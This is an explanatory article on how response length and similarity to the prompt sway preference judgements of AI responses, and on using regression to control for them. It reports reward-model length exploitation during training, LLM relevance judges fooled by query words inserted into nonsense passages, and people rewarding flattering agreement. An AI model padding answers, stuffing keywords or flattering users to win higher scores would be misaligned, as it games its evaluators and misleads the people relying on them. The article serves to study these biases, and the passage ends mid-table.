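# Length and prompt similarity in preference judgements of AI responses, and how to control for them in regression

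## Preference labels, surface features and the question a control answers

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often need to know which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They show both responses to a judge and record the judge's choice as a preference label. Developers use these labels to train and rank models, so the models can end up with the judges' habits.

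Judges' choices vary with surface features of the text, including its length and its similarity to the prompt. In many datasets, longer responses win more often. Analysts try to measure and remove both effects with regression, a statistical method that relates one quantity to several others at once. Knowing what the resulting estimate measures is harder than running the regression.

### From a choice to a label

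Two responses answer the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Response A reads: "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge because starch recrystallises quickly at temperatures just above freezing, which makes the crumb firm and dry. To keep bread fresh, store it at room temperature for a day or two, or slice it and freeze it." Response B reads: "Starch recrystallises quickly just above freezing, so the crumb turns firm."

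A has 43 words and B has 11. The length difference, always A's length minus B's, is 32 words. A repeats six of the prompt's nine words, while B repeats only "the". Such word overlap is one measure of prompt similarity. Another compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent what a text means. The label is 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if the judge picks B.

Both responses give the same explanation. A judge who picks A may like the extra words, the repetition of the question's wording or the storage advice, and we cannot tell which from one label. We can narrow down the reason with many labels, provided the response pairs differ in different combinations of these features.

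Preference labels come from several kinds of interface. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes side-by-side choices, choices that allow a tie, and graded scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce the graded answers to a win or loss before training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and that the researchers trained on every pair in the ranking, which gives 36 pairs for nine responses. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need not be correct, because it only has to be preferred to the alternative and both may be wrong.

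One main use of the labels is to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, and a chatbot then learns to write responses that score highly. The other main use is to rank models. On the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors vote between responses from two models, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model.

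The grader is whoever or whatever gives the label. It may be a person, a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model scores each response, and the response with the higher score is labelled as preferred. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or score responses, usually because people are slow and expensive. A length effect can have a different origin in each kind of grader. A reward model learns it from its training labels, while people take shortcuts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that annotators rely on superficial properties such as fluency because checking facts takes more effort.

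### Regression from the beginning

A regression has an outcome, the quantity the analyst wants to explain. Here that is the label. It also has covariates, measured variables that may help to explain the outcome. With length and similarity as covariates, the simplest version is:

label = *a* + *b* × (length difference) + *c* × (similarity difference) + error

A computer finds the intercept *a* and the coefficients *b* and *c* that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels. The average of a 0/1 label is the share of pairs A won, so *b* is the change in A's chance of winning when the length difference grows by one unit and the similarity difference stays the same. The intercept is A's predicted chance of winning when the two responses match on both features. The error term covers everything else that influenced the grader.

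"Holding other things equal" means that similarity stays constant. A small invented table illustrates this with the number of times a grader chose A in 200 pairs.

| | A resembles the prompt more | B resembles the prompt more | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 56 of 80 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |
| B is longer | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

In the last column, A wins 24 percentage points more often when it is longer, but within each of the other two columns, length makes no difference. The longer response was usually more similar to the prompt, and the choices tracked similarity. A regression on length alone would give a coefficient of 24 points, and adding similarity would reduce it to zero. When covariates take many values, few pairs match exactly on similarity, so the regression uses its equation to estimate the missing comparisons, and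 those estimates will be wrong if the equation has the wrong form.

An analyst who drew a new sample of labels would get slightly different coefficients. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and an interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate covers the true value in about 95% of samples. If a grader chooses A in half of 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. With 100 pairs it is 5 points. This formula assumes independent labels, and the 36 labels from one person's ranking of nine responses are not independent, so they carry less information than 36 labels from 36 people on 36 prompts. A coefficient can also have a small standard error and still be biased because the regression omits an important covariate.

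### Confounders and mediators

We cannot tell from the counts in the table whether the effect of length is 24 points or zero, because that depends on why length and similarity are correlated.

Suppose some responses restate the question before answering it, and graders like that. Restating makes a response both longer and more similar to the prompt. Similarity is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature under study (here, length) and the label. The correct estimate of length's effect is then zero, not 24 points.

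Now suppose that writers first decide how much to write, that longer answers pick up more of the prompt's words, and that graders like to see those words. Similarity is then a mediator, a variable through which the feature under study influences the label. Lengthening a response in the ordinary way really would raise its chance of winning by 24 points. The zero is also correct, but it measures only the effect length has apart from bringing in the prompt's words.

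For a reasoning question, a step-by-step explanation makes a response longer and may also make it better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, name such explanations as a possible confounder that they could not rule out with their data. Information is the obvious mediator. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length raises a response's win rate mainly because longer responses contain more information. An analyst who controls for the amount of information will therefore find a smaller length effect, but should not conclude that graders are indifferent to length.

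### When a preference is a bias

A preference for length is a bias when it pulls labels away from what the grader is supposed to judge. To call it a bias, an analyst needs a standard other than the label itself.

Labelling instructions can set the standard for whether a preference is a mistake. OpenAI's guidance to its InstructGPT labellers included, among its examples of helpful behaviour, avoiding long or rambling answers and not repeating information from the question. A labeller working under that guidance who chose the longer bread response because it restated the question would have made a mistake, but an ordinary user who preferred it for the same reason would not.

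Length bias can be measured more precisely when one answer in each pair is known to be correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 20 points. A judge that ignores length scores zero, even if longer answers are better in most pairs. The paper applies the same idea to informativeness. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to little better than guessing. A preference for informative content can therefore also be a bias if the judge does not check whether the content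 is true.

The stakes are higher in medicine, where, according to *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinical answers that win comparisons are systematically longer than those that lose, but often no better on the criteria relevant to patient safety.

On the other hand, a longer answer may contain more of what the reader wants. Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the judge. Asking for detailed responses raised the win rate and asking for concise ones lowered it. But a response pasted three times did worse than a single copy, so word count alone did not raise the win rate. In some tasks, the extra words improve the response. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating the requests that language learners write, notes that supportive phrases make a request both longer and more appropriate. It therefore checks whether an LLM judge rewards length more than human raters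 do, which treats the human raters as the standard.

Some people also just want longer or shorter responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, searched the written feedback of 1,396 people who had rated AI responses. Using rules that missed most indirect requests, they found that 24% had asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses and 7% had asked at least once for shorter ones. People who asked for shorter responses also gave length less weight in their ratings, and it would be odd to call that a bias. An average can hide such differences. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a user with average tastes slightly prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one without, but 42% of users prefer the one without.

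Similarity to the prompt needs even more caution, since a relevant answer must resemble the question to some degree. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt, and annotators rated these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. That preference is desirable. Chen and colleagues measure "relevance to prompt" as the embedding similarity between response and prompt, which captures both relevance and surface resemblance, so any competent grader should show some positive effect of similarity. Resemblance is suspect when it exceeds what relevance requires, as when a response opens by restating the question.

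Regression sometimes cannot separate a bias towards longer responses from a preference for better ones. In the original human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of methods for assessing quality, the longer output was also the higher-quality one 99.3% of the time. Controlling for length there would also remove almost all the difference in quality.

### Three questions that sound alike

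Analysts who "control for length" may be asking any of three questions. They can answer all three with the same regression, but each answer comes from different coefficients, and length plays a different role in each.

| Question | Coefficient to read | Part that length plays |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grader reward length itself? | Length difference | The feature under study |
| Would one model still beat another at equal length? | Which model wrote the response | A mediator between model and label |
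| Does another trait, such as warmth, matter at a fixed length? | Difference in warmth | A confounder or a mediator, depending on how warmth and length are related |

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed all three in one experiment. In it, 530 people compared four models: a generic one, one trained further on many people's preferences, one trained further to adapt to the individual, and one given a description of the user in its prompt. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw a response from each model and picked a favourite.

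The researchers found that longer opening responses won more often. They used the opening response because length is ambiguous later in a conversation. People may prefer a model that writes more, or they may talk for longer with a model they already prefer.

They then compared the models with and without length as a covariate. Both models with further training wrote longer responses than the generic one, and both lost part of their lead when the regression controlled for length. The individually adapted model kept a clear advantage on every measure. The model with the user description wrote the shortest responses, and controlling for length removed much of its apparent weakness.

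An LLM judge scored the responses on four other traits: relationship-seeking (the model presents itself as a social companion, which is close to warmth), flattery and agreement, specific detail, and taking clear positions. With length in the regression, people still gave higher ratings to responses that scored higher on the first three. Taking clear positions made no difference.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A grader may reward length heavily, yet controlling for length may barely change the ranking because the models write responses of similar length. And if a model keeps its lead at equal length, the grader may still have rewarded length.

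Li and colleagues call length a confounder in their model rankings, though they add that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. By the definitions above, length is a mediator, because a model's habits determine how long its responses are, and that length then influences the vote. It is reasonable to want their adjusted ranking, but it compares the models as if they did not differ in length, while users get responses at each model's usual length.

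Warmth raises a different difficulty because friendly sentences add length. If a warm response and a neutral one have the same number of words, the neutral one has other content in place of the friendly sentences. The warmth coefficient at fixed length therefore reflects both the friendly sentences and the loss of the content they replaced.

### An invented dataset

A single invented dataset will serve for the worked examples. It has 1,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering a different prompt and each judged by a different grader, so the labels are independent. A coin toss decided which response in each pair became A, and there are no ties. Each row holds a length difference in words, a similarity difference on a scale where identical texts score 1, and a label. Three rows might look like this:

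| Length difference (A minus B) | Similarity difference (A minus B) | Label (1 = grader chose A) |
|---|---|---|
| +120 | +0.05 | 1 |
| −40 | +0.10 | 1 |
| −210 | −0.02 | 0 |

In the middle row, the grader chose A although it was 40 words shorter. A was also more similar to the prompt, which may or may not explain the choice.

The dataset has no columns for correctness, warmth or the model that wrote each response, so comparing two models or measuring warmth would require adding the relevant column. If longer responses in these pairs also tend to be more correct, the coefficient on length will include part of the effect of correctness.

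## What response length does to human and model judgements

Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups noticed that language models wrote longer responses after training against a reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this mainly to the reward models, though most of the groups dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm.

They trained reward models on three sets of preference labels. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes on the website Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses under different instructions, one of which might ask for unhelpful output. The response written under the better instruction was labelled as preferred, without anyone judging the responses themselves.

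| Dataset | How often the longer response is preferred | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The labels favoured longer responses only modestly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. The researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt, calculated the correlation between length and reward among the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 means that they rise together along a straight line. Because each correlation compares responses to the same prompt, differences between prompts cannot produce it, but differences in quality can if the longer responses were also better.

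Singhal and colleagues then trained chatbots against these reward models. On WebGPT questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared responses within each band. Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT occurred within bands, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer responses.

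They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting WebGPT chatbot to its starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost matching the 58% for the chatbot trained on the real reward model. Length alone did not explain this result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight responses from the starting model, it won only 48% of the time, although these responses averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained chatbot's averaged 118. The researchers suspect that a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model's writing discouraged empty repetition, so the chatbot reached its target length by describing things more fully.

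Hu and colleagues later looked at 14 public preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. They also asked GPT-4 for ordinary, concise and detailed answers to the same prompts and scored them with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest. In nine of the ten, going from ordinary to concise lowered the score more than going from ordinary to detailed raised it. Either length matters less as responses grow, or asking for concise answers changed the length more than asking for detailed ones did.

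### Votes from Arena users

These early results did not adjust for what the responses contained. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* adjusts for a good deal of it, using 128,317 English-language votes that Arena's users cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025. Its regression holds constant which model wrote the response, which side of the screen it appeared on, how accurate an LLM judge thought it was, and 12 other features of style, such as lists, bold text and tone. With all of these equal, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. (A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.)

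The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling counts as the same distance. One response in ten had 81 tokens or fewer, and one in ten had about 1,700 or more. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is slightly more than a threefold increase in length. On that assumption, doubling a response's length would raise its chance of winning from 50% to only about 56%.

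For comparison, the same regression estimates that a response scoring 10 out of 10 for accuracy beats one scoring 7 in 57% of cases, and that a 7 beats a 3 in 73%. Tripling the length therefore had a slightly larger effect than raising accuracy from 7 to 10, but a much smaller one than raising it from 3 (mostly wrong) to 7 (mostly right).

The effect of length also depends on the prompt. The researchers gave each prompt three scores, designed to predict which features separate winning responses from losing ones. When the second score is one standard deviation above average, the longer response wins 66% of the time instead of 60%. The equation implies about 53% when that score is one standard deviation below average, so for some prompts even a threefold difference in length has little effect on which response wins. The researchers built the scores from the same votes they used to estimate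 preferences, so the variation between prompts may look somewhat larger than it would in new data.

The study estimates that 9% of users prefer shorter responses. The researchers did not track individual voters, so they inferred this from the pattern of votes, assuming that preferences for length follow a bell curve.

The 60% estimate includes both the effect of extra words and the value of any useful information they added, because the regression controls for accuracy but not completeness. The accuracy control could also distort the estimate. If the LLM judge gave longer responses higher accuracy scores than they deserved, the regression would attribute part of the effect of length to accuracy.

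### Clinicians' choices

*Preferred, Not Safer* collected 26,804 comparisons from at least 736 clinicians, who did not know which model had written which response. The responses these experts preferred were systematically longer.

The clinicians also rated responses from −2 to 2 on accuracy and on harmlessness. The researchers counted a rating of −1 or below as a failure, since it meant the response was misleading or unsafe. Among the shorter responses, 24% of accuracy ratings were failures, compared with 50% among the longer ones. For harmlessness, the figures were 23% and 50%.

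Harder cases probably call for longer answers and also cause more mistakes, so the comparison does not show that adding words makes a medical answer dangerous. Accuracy failures also rose with prompt length, from 24% to 39%. The models did not all face the same cases, and some models had to read heart traces from images, which they did very badly. The comparison does show that a clinician who took length as a sign of safety would often be wrong.

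A smaller analysis covers choices where the same clinician had rated both responses. Clinicians rarely chose the response they had rated lower, doing so in 2.1% of pairs for accuracy and 4.0% for harmlessness. But the chosen response was rated no better than the rejected one in 39% of pairs for accuracy and 46% for harmlessness. In many comparisons, then, clinicians saw no difference in safety and chose for other reasons.

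Length may have been one of the other influences on the clinicians' choices, but the study cannot show how much it mattered. Length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, used together, predicted the choices slightly better than the accuracy and harmlessness ratings did. The scores were 0.59 and 0.55, on a scale where 0 means that the features do not help. All the features together scored only 0.73, so the two groups largely account for the same choices. It is also reasonable for a clinician to prefer the more complete of two equally safe answers.

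### Newer reward models

Developers of reward models have known about the length preference for several years, and some now select their training data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. The table gives the correlation between reward and length in three settings.

| Reward model | Responses to different prompts, pooled | Responses to the same general request | Responses to the same maths question |
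|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The pooled correlations have no controls. If some prompts call for long responses and also tend to get high scores, length and reward will be correlated even if length has no effect on reward among responses to the same prompt. The other two columns rule this out by comparing 64 responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. None of the three columns controls for quality. The pooled figures also come from a different benchmark and use ranks instead of raw values, so differences between prompts may not explain the whole gap between the pooled figures and the other two columns.

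The distinction between pooled and within-prompt correlations matters because developers usually use a reward model to choose among responses to one prompt. Fein and colleagues tried an earlier correction that adjusts rewards for length across all prompts at once. It cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, so the pooled figure alone would have been misleading.

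Singhal and colleagues (2023) also measured correlations within prompts and found values between 0.55 and 0.72, so the newer models appear to depend much less on length. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two studies used different prompts and different models to write the responses.

Some of the newer reward models have overcorrected and penalise long answers. Fein and colleagues took school maths questions and prepared three answers to each: an incorrect one, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average), and a longer rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually picked it when it was long. Several of the newer models picked the correct answer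 more often when it was short, and sometimes scored the incorrect answer above the long correct one. The language model that rewrote the answers may have made them worse in other ways, which would explain part of the penalty.

The newer models' correlations on maths questions were close to zero, but the models still penalised the long rewrites. A near-zero correlation among ordinary answers does not show how a reward model will score an answer nearly three times as long.

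In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) also found a weak effect of length, using Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpful and harmless responses. They gave ten reward models four extra measurements: length, toxicity, whether the response refused the request, and its similarity to the prompt. Together, these improved predictions of which response people had chosen, but each had only a weak effect by itself. Length may therefore matter mainly in combination with other features. For example, people may judge a long refusal differently from a long explanation.

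### Where longer responses stop winning

Hosking and colleagues plotted quality ratings against length for 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Ratings rose with length until the responses became repetitive, and then fell. Different annotators marked the repetition, so the raters had no list of errors to prompt them.

The turning point depends partly on the models in the study. Two of them repeated themselves in more than 5% of their responses, and another did so in 0.3%. A model that can write at length without repetition might keep gaining beyond that point. The plot also mixes three tasks that call for different lengths.

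Hu and colleagues found a similar curve with GPT-4 as the judge. They told GPT-4 to answer within set word limits and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The last column of this table shows each change in win rate divided by the change in length.

| Average length in words | Win rate against ordinary answers | Change per extra 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 21% | |
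| 355 | 47% | +13 points |
| 541 | 63% | +8 points |
| 708 | 71% | +5 points |
| 913 | 67% | −2 points |

The effect of length is very large between the two shortest groups, but small and negative between the two longest. A regression with a single coefficient for length in words would give some average of the four changes, which might not describe any of them well.

### Why longer responses win

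The best-supported explanation is that longer responses contain more information. In Hu and colleagues' test, three copies of an answer pasted together lost to a single copy. They also asked GPT-4 for lengthy answers full of broad, unrelated detail, and these won far less than half the time against ordinary answers. People responded to detail in much the same way as the LLM judge. When 25 people who worked with language models compared answers, detailed answers beat ordinary ones 62% of the time, while concise answers beat ordinary ones only 11% of the time.

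Information is hard to measure separately from length, however. Hu and colleagues used conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much content a response carries given its prompt. In the word-limit experiment, conditional entropy rose with each increase in the limit, including the last, when the win rate fell. The amount of information therefore cannot fully explain the win rate. The researchers suggest that very long answers lose consistency, which outweighs the extra content.

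People may also read length as a sign of effort or competence. Someone who cannot check an answer may assume that the writer of a long one knows the subject. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Hosking and colleagues, who told models to write more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. They checked some of the responses for factual errors and compared their results with those of paid annotators.

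| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by annotators | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the assertive responses, but the annotators noticed the fewest there. Annotators therefore use the manner of a response to judge its substance. But the experiment varied tone and vocabulary, so it supports the same explanation for length only by analogy. To test length directly, researchers would have to add words that carry no information, keep the tone the same, and ask people how competent the writer seemed.

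The third explanation is that reward models amplify a small skew in their training labels. Results from WebGPT show how this can happen. Always picking the longer response would match 55.7% of the labels, and the trained reward model matched 61.5%, so it had learned little beyond this rule. If a reward model could detect only length, it would fit the labels best by always scoring longer responses higher. Its scores would then follow length almost perfectly, even though the people who labelled the data had only a slight preference for longer responses. A high correlation between reward and length can therefore mean that the model has failed to learn anything else.

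Singhal and colleagues found direct signs of this when they followed individual pairs through training. For most pairs, the reward model gave both responses similar scores. When it had a strong preference, it usually favoured the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes came from choosing the longer response.

They also removed pairs from the training data until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. If the skew in the labels causes the correlation, this should eliminate it. On WebGPT the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and on Stack from 0.55 to −0.09. But on RLCD it only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the skew cannot be the whole cause there. Perhaps the reward model had learned to favour some other feature that was more common in long responses.

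Balancing also reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which again suggests that the model had learned little apart from length. The Stack model still reached 61.9%, so it had learned other things that predicted people's votes.

### Why the estimates differ

Studies disagree partly because of the statistics they report. A win rate such as "the longer response won 56% of the time" gives a difference of two words the same weight as a difference of 500. If most pairs in a dataset are close in length, the win rate will be near 50% even if large differences strongly affect graders' judgements.

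Correlations with length also depend on how much the lengths vary. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score for every word, and the rest of the score is unrelated to length and has a standard deviation of 1. If the responses' lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, the correlation between length and reward is 0.45. If the standard deviation is 200 words, the correlation is 0.89, although the reward per word is the same. This is one reason the fall in correlations since 2023 is not an exact measure of progress.

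The effect of length depends on the task. A correct solution to a school maths problem can be very short, and a summary has to be fairly short, but an open-ended question usually leaves room for another useful paragraph. Even within one website, Arena, the share of votes for a response three times as long as its rival ranged from about 53% to 66% across tasks.

Graders also differ, and LLM judges can differ because of their instructions. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), a language model played various students and chose between two answers from a tutor. Some of the student descriptions included a preferred answer length. On a sample of choices, the model agreed with each of two of the researchers 73% to 74% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. A length effect estimated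 from such labels would depend on which students the researchers had described. If many of those students liked brief answers, the same model could appear biased against length.

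## What similarity to the prompt does to judgements

A response can resemble a prompt in at least four ways. It can repeat the prompt's words, cover the same subject, match the user's style or agree with the user. Suppose a user writes, "hey, the fridge keeps bread fresh longest, right?" Each response below shows one kind of similarity with little or none of the others.

| Kind of similarity | Response |
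|---|---|
| Repeats the words | "Fridge", "keeps", "bread" and "fresh" are English words. |
| Same subject | Loaves go stale sooner when chilled. |
| Same style | no idea, sorry! |
| Agreement | Yes, you are correct. |

Prompt similarity here means repeated words and a shared subject. The two usually go together, because it is hard to answer a question about bread without writing "bread". Style and agreement need separate measures.

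Researchers often measure style by function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which people choose without much thought. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, compare how often the user and the chatbot use nine categories of these words. Measures of word overlap often discard function words because these words carry little meaning. A response can therefore match the user's style closely while sharing no content words with the prompt.

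Agreement is even harder to detect from similarity. "The fridge keeps bread fresh longest" and "The fridge does not keep bread fresh longest" share nearly all their words but give opposite answers. A user who believes the first may well prefer it. Chen and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues showing that people prefer responses that agree with them. Agreement therefore needs its own score, like the one Kirk and colleagues used for flattery and agreement. Responses in conversations about the user's values scored higher than those in the reference conversations. They were also slightly shorter, so controlling for length would not have accounted for the difference.

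### Length and similarity in one regression

The most direct estimate for chat responses comes from Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants wrote an opening prompt, up to four models answered it, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 ratings from 7,978 conversations, with 21 models among them. Its regression has this form:

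rating = conversation intercept + model intercept + screen-position intercept + (12 features × their coefficients) + error

A separate intercept for every conversation, called a fixed effect, removes whatever the answers in that conversation have in common, including the prompt and how generous the rater is. The coefficients therefore come only from comparing answers that the same person rated for the same prompt. The model intercepts likewise remove each model's average quality.

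The researchers measured length as the logarithm of the word count and similarity by comparing embeddings of the response and the prompt. They divided each feature by its standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. Each coefficient is therefore the predicted difference in rating points for a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the response | Change in rating |
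|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (not cut off, no repetition) | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the user's description of themselves | +0.83 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

The top two estimates, for length and similarity, are moderate in size and precise, with standard errors of 0.31 and 0.19. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. One standard deviation of length corresponds to about a tenth of that gap, and one of similarity to about a fourteenth. Adding all 12 features raised the share of variation that the regression explained from 19.5% to 25.6%, so the features do not account for most of what people rewarded.

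Length has a larger coefficient than similarity, but part of the gap may come from measurement error. Word counts are exact, whereas an embedding only roughly measures how closely a response resembles a prompt. Random error in a covariate usually shrinks its coefficient, so the larger coefficient for length does not prove that people care more about length than about similarity.

For comparison, the fifth row gives the effect of a response's similarity to the short self-description each participant wrote before the conversations. This made much less difference than similarity to the prompt, and it made none in later turns.

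### Two answers from the same model

Model intercepts control for each model's average quality, but a model may be especially good at certain prompts and also give longer answers to them. The length coefficient would then include some of the effect of quality. The later turns of the conversations provide a stricter test because participants compared two answers from the same model in those turns.

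In 17,908 such pairs, the coefficients were 1.84 points for length and 1.12 points for similarity, each about a third of its first-turn value. Part of the first-turn estimates may therefore reflect differences between models. But two answers from one model also tend to be alike, so one standard deviation may be a smaller difference in these pairs than in the first turn. The participants were also partway through a conversation with a model they had already chosen. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the direction of both effects than for their size.

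These features also predict individual choices only slightly better than guessing. The researchers used the first-turn coefficients to predict which of the two answers each participant would prefer, and were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Variation between prompts and people

The effect of response length was 1.38 points larger for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and 1.68 points larger on controversial topics than in conversations on a subject of the participant's choice. The coefficient for similarity to the prompt was 1.43 points lower on controversial topics and did not clearly change with prompt length.

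One possible reason is that a response can restate a controversial question carefully and then decline to answer it. Such a response would score high on similarity but disappoint the user. The regression controls for refusals only by counting phrases from a fixed list, so it would miss evasive answers that don't use those phrases.

Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues found no such differences for similarity after adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, but the similarity coefficient did vary between conversations. This fits the idea that similarity matters because of what the question needs, while length is partly a matter of taste.

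### Similarity and perceived helpfulness

If responses more similar to the prompt get higher ratings because they are more relevant, people should also describe them as more helpful. After each conversation, participants rated the helpfulness of the response they had chosen. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with how much more similar to the prompt the chosen response was than its rivals. A difference of one standard deviation in similarity went with a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations in perceived helpfulness. The link was stronger for lists and headings, at 0.07.

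This result is weaker evidence against the importance of relevance than it seems, because participants rated helpfulness only for the responses they had chosen. Those ratings averaged 82 out of 100, and participants had already rejected most of the irrelevant responses, which left little variation for similarity to explain. When the researchers used the chosen response's own similarity to the prompt, instead of how far it exceeded that of the other responses, the association rose to 0.07. That is still small, so "relevance to prompt", as the researchers call the measure, is too strong a name for embedding similarity.

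There is better evidence that a link between response and prompt can indicate quality. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a method called FLIP, in which a language model infers the prompt from the response alone. The closer the inferred prompt is to the real one, the higher the response scores. On one part of a benchmark where the task is to pick the best of four responses, a model with 13 billion parameters succeeded 71% of the time with FLIP, but only 25% of the time, no better than chance, when prompted to judge the responses directly. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 75% and 73%, so the method mainly helps weaker models.

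FLIP compares a guessed prompt with the real one, so it does not measure how closely the response itself resembles the prompt. But the researchers report that responses that begin by repeating the instruction are often of high quality. A positive coefficient on similarity in a regression may therefore reflect careful answers that happen to restate the question. As an exception, the researchers note that a close match between the guessed and real prompts can mean that the model complied with a dangerous request it should have refused.

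### Query words in irrelevant passages

To test whether words repeated from the prompt influence a grader by themselves, researchers have to add them without improving the answer. Two studies did this with LLM judges of search results, which label a single passage's relevance to a query from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) rather than choose between two chat responses.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine language models with human assessors on 4,222 real passages. The assessors judged 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4 with a simple prompt judged 53% relevant. The passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

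The researchers then built passages of 100 random words, one for each of 53 queries, and inserted the query at a random point. The passages were nonsense, so the correct label was always 0. GPT-4 with the simple prompt labelled about 26% of them perfectly relevant. With only 53 passages, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, but the true rate is clearly well above zero. GPT-4 made fewer errors when the query's words were scattered through the passage than when the whole query was inserted. Two prompts with more detail also reduced the errors.

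A second set of passages was real text that both the model and the human assessors had labelled irrelevant. Inserting the query or its words into these passages caused mistakes more often, but most of GPT-4's new labels were only 1, which means the passage seems related to the query but does not answer it. This mistake is easier to understand, because a search engine had returned each passage for that query.

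The nine models differed greatly in how well they resisted the nonsense passages. GPT-4o did well, although it was newer and cheaper to run than GPT-4. The researchers also inserted the query once into random passages of 200 and 400 words. Most models showed no consistent change, so diluting the query in more text did not reliably protect them.

### Separating the words from the answer

Inserting a whole query into a passage adds the query's words, but it also signals what the passage is supposed to be about. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of inserted sentence to separate the effect of words from that of meaning. They tested four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) as judges, placing each kind of sentence at the start of passages that both people and the models had labelled irrelevant.

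| Inserted sentence | Example for the query "do goldfish grow" | Labels the models gave |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the query without using its words | These orange fish get bigger all their lives | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| Uses the words without answering | A remark that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of grouped words | Mostly 0 from Qwen, but about as high as for a real answer from Gemma |
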